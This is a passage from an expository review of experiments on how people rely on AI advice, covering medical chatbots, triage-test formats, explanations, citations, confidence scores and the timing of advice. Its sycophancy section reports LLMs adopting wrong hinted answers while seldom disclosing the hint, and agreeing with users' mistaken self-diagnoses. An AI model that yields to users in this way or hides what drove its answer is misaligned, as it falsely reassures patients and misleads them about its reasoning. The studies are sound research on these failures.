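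There is less evidence about what people do with an LLM's advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked laypeople to judge how urgently a case needed care before and after they used a tool. With an LLM, their accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. With a symptom-checking app that the researchers had chosen for its good performance, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Such apps typically ask the user a series of questions, which may explain the difference. The result also shows that people without medical training can benefit from accurate medical software.

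An LLM can greatly help people with some medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students were probably better than the Oxford participants at judging which findings mattered and whether the LLM's answer fitted them.

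A much larger trial could help settle the question. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare an LLM with ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025. The university does not appear to have published the results.

Besides the age of the models, the Oxford result calls for caution because the participants were not ill. A real patient can say where it hurts without remembering a text, but may be frightened and has no written summary of the symptoms. The scenarios covered common conditions, where a search engine or general knowledge may serve people well, so an LLM might have a larger advantage with rare diseases. Participants also received a flat £2.25, which gave them little reason to reread a long conversation. In the film experiments described earlier,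 paying participants for accuracy reduced the harm from wrong AI advice only a little, but those payments were a few cents, and people deciding about their own health have far more at stake.

### Chatbots that interview the user

Doctors ask patients about important facts they might not volunteer, and a chatbot can do the same. Breda and colleagues tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One responded to whatever the person said. The other four interviewed the person first, two with standard questions from medical training and two with questions chosen by the LLM.

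Some participants later reported a health professional's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five suggestions. Each of the four interviewing chatbots was more accurate than the one that left the conversation to the user, by about 28% on average. The LLM was about as accurate with its own questions (72.1%) as with the standard ones (77.5%), and the difference could be due to chance.

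Doctors who read the same conversations and listed possible diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbots. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors because they could not question the patients.

The experiment used real symptoms and is good evidence that interviews can reduce the early loss. But it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it. A person who receives five possible diagnoses still has to choose among them, and the Oxford participants lost the most at that step. The accuracy figures also cover only the participants who reported a diagnosis, fewer than one in ten.

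Sayres and colleagues developed a chatbot that asks for missing information and tested several versions with people who had health questions of their own. When the chatbot asked only questions for the first four turns, all ten participants answered some of them, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. When a later version put its questions in or after long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answers into a separate column, so that the main conversation contained only the questions.

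They compared this design with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in an experiment with 130 people. The ordinary version asked no question in 90% of its first replies, while the new one asked a specific question in 88%. With the new version, conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns instead of 3.3, and people more often supplied the details the chatbot had asked for. Because the layout and the chatbot's behaviour changed together, the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

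Asking good questions is also difficult for an LLM. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex cases of blood cancer and had them request further information one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. All 32 did worst at working out which diseases were still possible, which a doctor needs to know to choose the next question. Everyday symptoms are easier, and newer models tended to score higher. But an LLM that answers exam questions almost perfectly may still fail to ask for information that would change its answer.

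Chatbots have also begun to interview patients in clinics. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. None met the preset safety criteria for stopping it, but the doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot took better or worse histories than clinic staff would have.

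### What users' ratings can show

People in the 130-person study rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation than the ordinary one, but they had no clear preference when asked which they would use for a future question. Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether the questioning chatbot helped people understand their condition better.

Laypeople can judge whether an answer is clear and sympathetic, but often not whether it is right. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) cites several studies in which patients rated LLMs' medical answers as empathetic, trustworthy and high-quality. The Oxford participants who used GPT-4o were also more willing to recommend LLMs, although they had not made better decisions. High ratings may mean that people will accept a correct answer, but they would probably accept a well-written wrong one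 too.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that people were willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis but said they would follow a chatbot's advice less than a doctor's. Both findings are limited because they rest largely on what people said they would do.

### How the format of a test changes the score

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) soon reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The dispute over that figure shows how much a chatbot's measured accuracy can depend on the answer format it is given.

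Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department immediately. It could not ask questions first.

The 52% comes from 64 responses to four cases of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency.

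*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other leading models on the original 60 cases. It used either the original wording or a version in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two LLMs converted the written answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, four emergency cases |
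|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the failure rate in emergencies tripled between the first row and the last. Every written answer counted as a failure received a C. A typical one, which matched no letter on the scale, told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

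Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models chose the emergency department in 0 to 24% of trials when they had to answer with a letter, and in every trial when they could write freely. Neither format can therefore be assumed to show what a model would advise.

These results weaken the 52% figure but don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They also collected new answers in each format, so the advice may have differed between formats, as well as how it was scored. In an earlier version of their paper, they attributed the failures to the format and not to the models' capability, but they have since narrowed that claim.

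Part of the disagreement is medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in these emergencies. The doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily needed to go to an emergency department. Other tests have found the opposite tendency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots were good at recognising emergencies but tended to overestimate urgency.

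The form of the written answers may matter more to an actual user than their score. About 60% of the answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. This is reasonable in a conversation, but it leaves the patient to take the reading, interpret it and perhaps come back. The Oxford transcripts suggest that many people would not supply the missing fact.

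*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on when to seek care, describes replies that contain relevant medical information but do not make it easy for a layperson to see what to do now. A chatbot could reduce this problem by putting the most urgent action first, saying which explanation is most likely, and keeping the exceptions separate.

### When the user disagrees

A chatbot can also start with a correct response and then add wrong ones when the user supplies more details, as happened in two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read. People often suggest an explanation of their own, and several of the Oxford participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

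Afolabi and colleagues gave three LLMs 100 medical exam questions, then repeated the questions with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 followed the wrong hint 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT-5 had answered 92% of the questions correctly without hints, so its accuracy must have fallen to 26% or less with them. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so in about half of the cases, so a reader would often be unable to tell that the hint had influenced the answer.

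This test probably exaggerates what happens with patients. The hint gave the answer as a fact, which a model might reasonably treat as coming from someone who knew it. It also came before the model had answered, whereas patients usually object afterwards.

More realistic suggestions had a smaller effect in the ChatGPT Health test. Some versions of the cases included a relative or friend who played down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in cases where two adjacent levels of urgency were both defensible, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

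A chatbot should consider objections, because a patient may have information it lacks. Someone who replies that they had their gallbladder removed years ago has given an excellent reason to drop gallstones as a diagnosis. An objection without a reason is much weaker evidence. Suppose a chatbot's first answer is right 80% of the time, and users object to 10% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When a user objects, the answer still has a 57% chance of being right. The chatbot should then keep its answer, explain it, and ask why the user doubts it.

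A chatbot that agrees with users too easily would do the most harm to those who most need correcting. Someone who wrongly believes that their chest pain is indigestion is likely to say so, and if the chatbot then drops its correct warning and agrees, it falsely reassures them. The participants who discussed their lottery donations with ChatGPT-5.5 found it trustworthy and convincing while it largely accommodated their views, so patients may not recognise such agreement as a failure.

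## Experiments on explanations, citations and stated confidence

A chatbot that keeps a correct answer when a user objects has to give the user some reason to believe it. Designers have long hoped that showing why an AI chose an answer would also help users accept well-supported answers and reject the rest, which would reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance.

By 2020, many experiments seemed to support this hope, because people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in that evidence. In all eight earlier experiments they listed, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people judged the nutritional content of food correctly 46% of the time on their own and 74% of the time with the AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. When an AI is that much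 more accurate than its users, an explanation could raise their accuracy just by making them follow the AI's advice more often.

### Explanations that raised acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people would gain little by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, to do the same for book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people had scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

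Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases, picked by either software or a researcher, that favoured the answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a one- or two-sentence argument. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

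With just the AI's recommendation and confidence score, people did better on all three tasks than either they or the AI did alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people with this help 89%. When people also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation measurably improved on the confidence score for any task, even when a person had produced the explanation.

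As with the radiologists, there were both gains and losses behind the flat average. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes and became more careful after seeing a few.

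The logic questions show why an AI's reasons may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. A reader who cannot find the flaw in an argument learns little about whether an answer is right from seeing that the AI can argue for it.

By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the AI explains its correct answers convincingly more often than its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a user's belief in an answer from 80% to only 82%. If a second AI differs only in that it explains 30% of its wrong answers convincingly, a convincing explanation should raise belief to 92%.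 Users who give the first AI's explanations as much weight as the second's will accept too many of the first AI's errors.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. In their main example of a useful explanation, an AI draws the route out of a maze, and the user can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI only stated that the maze had a way out, the user would have to trust it or search the maze.

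An explanation that lets users check the answer can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time but always lets the user see whether it is right. A user who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest, and would then be right 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% of the time.

Few tasks let users verify an AI's answer from its explanation. Users can verify the answer to a factual question, such as where Albert Einstein was born, if the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source that states it. Highlighting is not enough to verify that a mixed film review is positive, because the user has to read the rest of the review to know whether the praise outweighs the complaints. No explanation can show that a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend is right, because the event has not happened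 yet. Most medical predictions can't be verified from an explanation either. A small change in the question can also change whether the answer is verifiable. A route drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, but not that the route is the shortest.

Explanations can sometimes expose a mistake even if they cannot confirm a correct answer. For example, a doctor should doubt an AI's diagnosis of lung cancer if the AI highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, because an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. A user may also reject a correct answer after noticing that the AI gave a bad reason for it.

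Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They recorded complementarity in all five tasks where it did. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no complementarity, and in the other three, people also achieved it without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, which makes the pattern less conclusive. Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had also listed one of the five successes, a quiz experiment, as a failure because the AI outperformed top players.

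Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they tested this by varying how much effort checking took. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit about 80% of the time. When it explained a wrong answer, the route it gave passed through a wall.

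| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with no explanation | Rose |
| Added a drawn route | Fell in the largest mazes, with no measurable change in small or medium ones |
| Gave the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | Rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0%, among 15 people |
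| Paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

In small mazes, a drawing of the AI's route saved people little effort because they could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the route. In the largest mazes, the drawing saved a lot of searching and raised overall accuracy. The written directions contained the same information but took much longer to check.

The effect of payment also fits. To someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth at most a fifth of the bonus, which is 0.2 cents for the small bonus and 10 cents for the large one. At the researchers' usual pay of $12 an hour, the small bonus would justify less than a second of checking and the large one 30 seconds. By contrast, offering the radiologists a bonus made no measurable difference to how much AI helped them, perhaps because they had no quick way to check a probability.

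People may also reject correct answers because checking them takes a lot of effort, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did not record people's first answers, so they could not measure how often seeing the route led someone to correct a mistake. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because every error was visible in the explanation.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations should make an LLM's answers easier to verify, but they also give readers a reason not to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more with citations, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

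In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured what doctors did, rather than what people said about their trust, as Ding and colleagues had. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the passages it finds to an LLM, and returns an answer with the passages it used. The LLM was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

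Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and marked whether each passage supported the answer. The researchers told them to judge support separately from whether the answer was correct. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

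Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. They accepted 64.3% of CORA's corrections (their RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong (their RSR). Both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

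| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues consider this the main danger. A passage may discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct for the patient. In Fok and Weld's terms, the citation makes only part of the check easy. The physician can quickly confirm that the passage is relevant, but still has to do the hardest part, which is working out what follows from it.

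The physicians' judgments of support were somewhat informative. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was right in 84% of those with apparent support and 67% of those without. So CORA was usually right even when its citations looked poor, but physicians rejected most of its corrections in those cases. In total, they missed 61 of CORA's corrections and gave up 17 correct answers because CORA was wrong. They therefore lost far more correct answers through under-reliance than through the error that Chanda and colleagues emphasise. Their final answers were also less accurate than CORA's, which by the study's counts were right in 87.5% of the decisions.

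The experiment does not show that citations caused these differences, because the researchers did not randomly assign how supportive the citations were. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Some groups were also small. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of keeping a correct answer runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support, and from 79% to 100% without it. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

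The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations and no group that reconsidered its own answers without CORA, so the citations' share of the rise in accuracy is unknown. The researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the material it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. Weak citations would probably be more common in ordinary use. A better test would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only share its topic, or no passages.

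### What a confidence score tells the user

An AI's answer can also come with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

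A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to accept. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for its best and worst answers. The score must also be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose another AI's stated confidence is 90% on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and it is right at those rates, so it is also right 70% of the time overall. A person who is right 65% of the time on both halves should follow it on the first half and ignore it on the second, which would make them right 77.5% of the time, more often than either alone. If the stated confidence were instead 95% and 70%, a person who took it at face value would always follow the AI and be right 70% of the time. If it were 60% and 40%, they would never follow the AI and would stay at 65%. Overstated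 or understated confidence can therefore remove the whole benefit of combining the person's judgment with the AI's.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people worked less well with an AI when it stated either too much or too little confidence. They asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people working alone got right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In a second experiment, the researchers told people at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. Each experiment had 126 participants.

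| Average stated confidence | Adoption of advice | Gain in accuracy (points) | Adoption, with warning and feedback | Gain, with warning and feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

When the AI's stated confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people's accuracy was about 5 points lower. Without help, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most thought it was about right.

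With the warning and feedback, about three quarters of participants recognised the problem, but their decisions did not measurably improve. People with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, so a remedy for over-reliance increased under-reliance. They also came to trust its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Someone who learns that an AI overstates its confidence by ten points should subtract ten points, but these participants seem to have treated the exaggeration as a sign that the AI was bad at the task.

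Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each, then showed them advice that was right half the time, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The label was appropriate in 8 puzzles, with high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading in 7 and medium in the other 5. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was appropriate and by 2 when it was misleading.

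Low stated confidence especially discouraged people from following correct advice. People who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer more often than they kept their own when the AI stated high confidence, but most kept their wrong answer when it stated low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of puzzles calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration can only be judged over many answers. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people follow the confidence label on each answer, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when they use a well-calibrated system. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

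On a four-point scale, people rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48) than with low confidence (1.87). They also rated it as more useful when the stated confidence matched whether the advice was correct, but the difference was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09). A developer trying to maximise these ratings would therefore have a reason to make the AI sound more confident than it should.

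### Wording and length

Chatbots usually give no confidence score, so users have to judge from the prose whether an answer is right. But an LLM does assign probabilities to possible answers, and these help predict whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with how likely 301 people thought the LLM was to be right after reading its explanation. Three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, answered the multiple-choice and trivia questions.

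People generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of guessing, while the models' internal probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Most of the information in those probabilities about the answers' reliability did not reach readers. Some of the overestimation reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers included many that were hard for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

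Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. The opening words described the LLM as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. There were three lengths, from a single sentence with no reasons to a paragraph of around 100 words. People's belief in the answers closely followed the stated confidence. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

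The researchers simulated a more honest chatbot by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

If an LLM is only 40% sure of the best of four options, a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose that option. The participants were in roughly this position. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the LLM's answer was right in 39%. Honestly stated doubt can improve a decision only if the user has an alternative, such as their own knowledge, a second source or the option of not answering. The radiologists and dermatologists had knowledge of their own, so well-worded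 doubt might help them more.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to show people what the AI found and let them draw their own conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with a realistic task, checking whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

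The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual human raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was about 11 percentage points more accurate. Using the majority answer for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried to help people with the difficult sentences, even though the AI was worse at them than people were. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output.

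| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The display that combined quotations with search results was the only one that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the quotations were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Factual claims also come close to meeting Fok and Weld's condition, because a quotation from a reliable page can settle whether a claim is true. Search results alone did not help, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered.

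When the AI was wrong, a verdict alone did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but a verdict with either a confidence score or the reasoning and quotations did. The dermatologists were also most likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's conclusion came with something that seemed to support it. Both results suggest that evidence is less likely to mislead people when they have to draw the conclusion themselves.

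When the AI was right, however, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were almost 7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the evidence. If accuracy fell to 40% when the verdict was wrong, the full display would do better than evidence alone wherever the AI was right more than about 78% of the time. Evidence alone suited these 280 sentences because the AI was so often wrong about them. Jain and colleagues report that a different display was most helpful across the full set.

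In a further round, 264 raters used the quotations and search results. Combining their majority answers for the difficult sentences with the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the improvement over the earlier 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the previous rounds could take part again.

Raters improved with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool, the accuracy of individuals working without the AI had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer measurably helped raters with the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A display that helps newcomers may therefore need to change as they learn the task.

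## Experiments on when and how advice is presented

A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI has to decide whether doctors see its answer when they open a case or only after recording their own, and how easily they can accept or change it. Researchers can vary these two things while keeping the advice the same, to measure how much they affect under-reliance and over-reliance.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

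Anchoring is the tendency for people's later judgments to lean towards the first information they receive or the first opinion they form. A doctor may anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first, or on their own diagnosis if they commit to one beforehand. Showing the AI's answer first should therefore reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight recorded their findings before seeing the output and could then revise them.

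The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flag from the start. The gap was 11 percentage points for less serious findings but only 2 points for those needing immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined the urgent ones more carefully regardless of the AI's advice.

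Fogliato and colleagues compared accuracy on the findings that radiologists usually agree about. When the AI was right, participants who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time, and those who first answered without it were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these differences are taken at face value, showing the output at once leads to higher accuracy when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But the differences are small for a study of 19 people. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output at once and 90% for those who answered first, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

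Two later experiments found that experts who answer first can still be strongly influenced by AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether or not this improved them. They seemed to rely on the AI more under time pressure. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, by Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), five junior hormone specialists diagnosed difficult cases and then reviewed an AI's output. When they had been wrong and the AI disagreed, they corrected their diagnosis 35% to 47% of the time. The veterinary radiologists may have been discouraged by having to go back over 33 answers per image, whereas these doctors gave only one main diagnosis and three alternatives per case.

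### First and second opinions from a chatbot

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether it matters if doctors see a chatbot's advice before or after they answer. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The AI-first group saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The doctor-first group answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and could then revise. The chatbot also compared its answers with the doctor's and commented on each diagnosis.

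| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. After doctors in the doctor-first group consulted the AI, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

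Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, so the trial cannot show how the order affected each kind of error. The 75% baseline comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

Doctors gained more in this trial than in Goh's first, which used the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the chatbot's collaborative design. Another likely reason is that they told doctors to paste in the whole case, so nobody lost a correct answer by describing the case badly. Their participants also had more experience with generative AI; 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

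### When the AI anchors on the user

A doctor who answers first can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor answered first, but only 3% where the AI did. They had told the chatbot to analyse the case independently, but it still seemed to draw on the doctor's answers.

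This makes the AI's agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and an AI that hasn't seen the diagnosis would list 90% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. If it lists the doctor's diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises to 91%. Suppose instead that seeing the doctor's answer leads the AI to include half of the doctor's diagnoses that it would otherwise have left out. It then lists 95% of correct diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones, so its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only to 79%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion will be too confident, and a doctor who was wrong is less likely to see a correction.

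Doctors can avoid this problem and still answer first. They can write down their diagnosis, give the AI only the case, and share their own view once it has answered.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

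Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead decide in general whether to follow the AI. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and, to cut carbohydrates, chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

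Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
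|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
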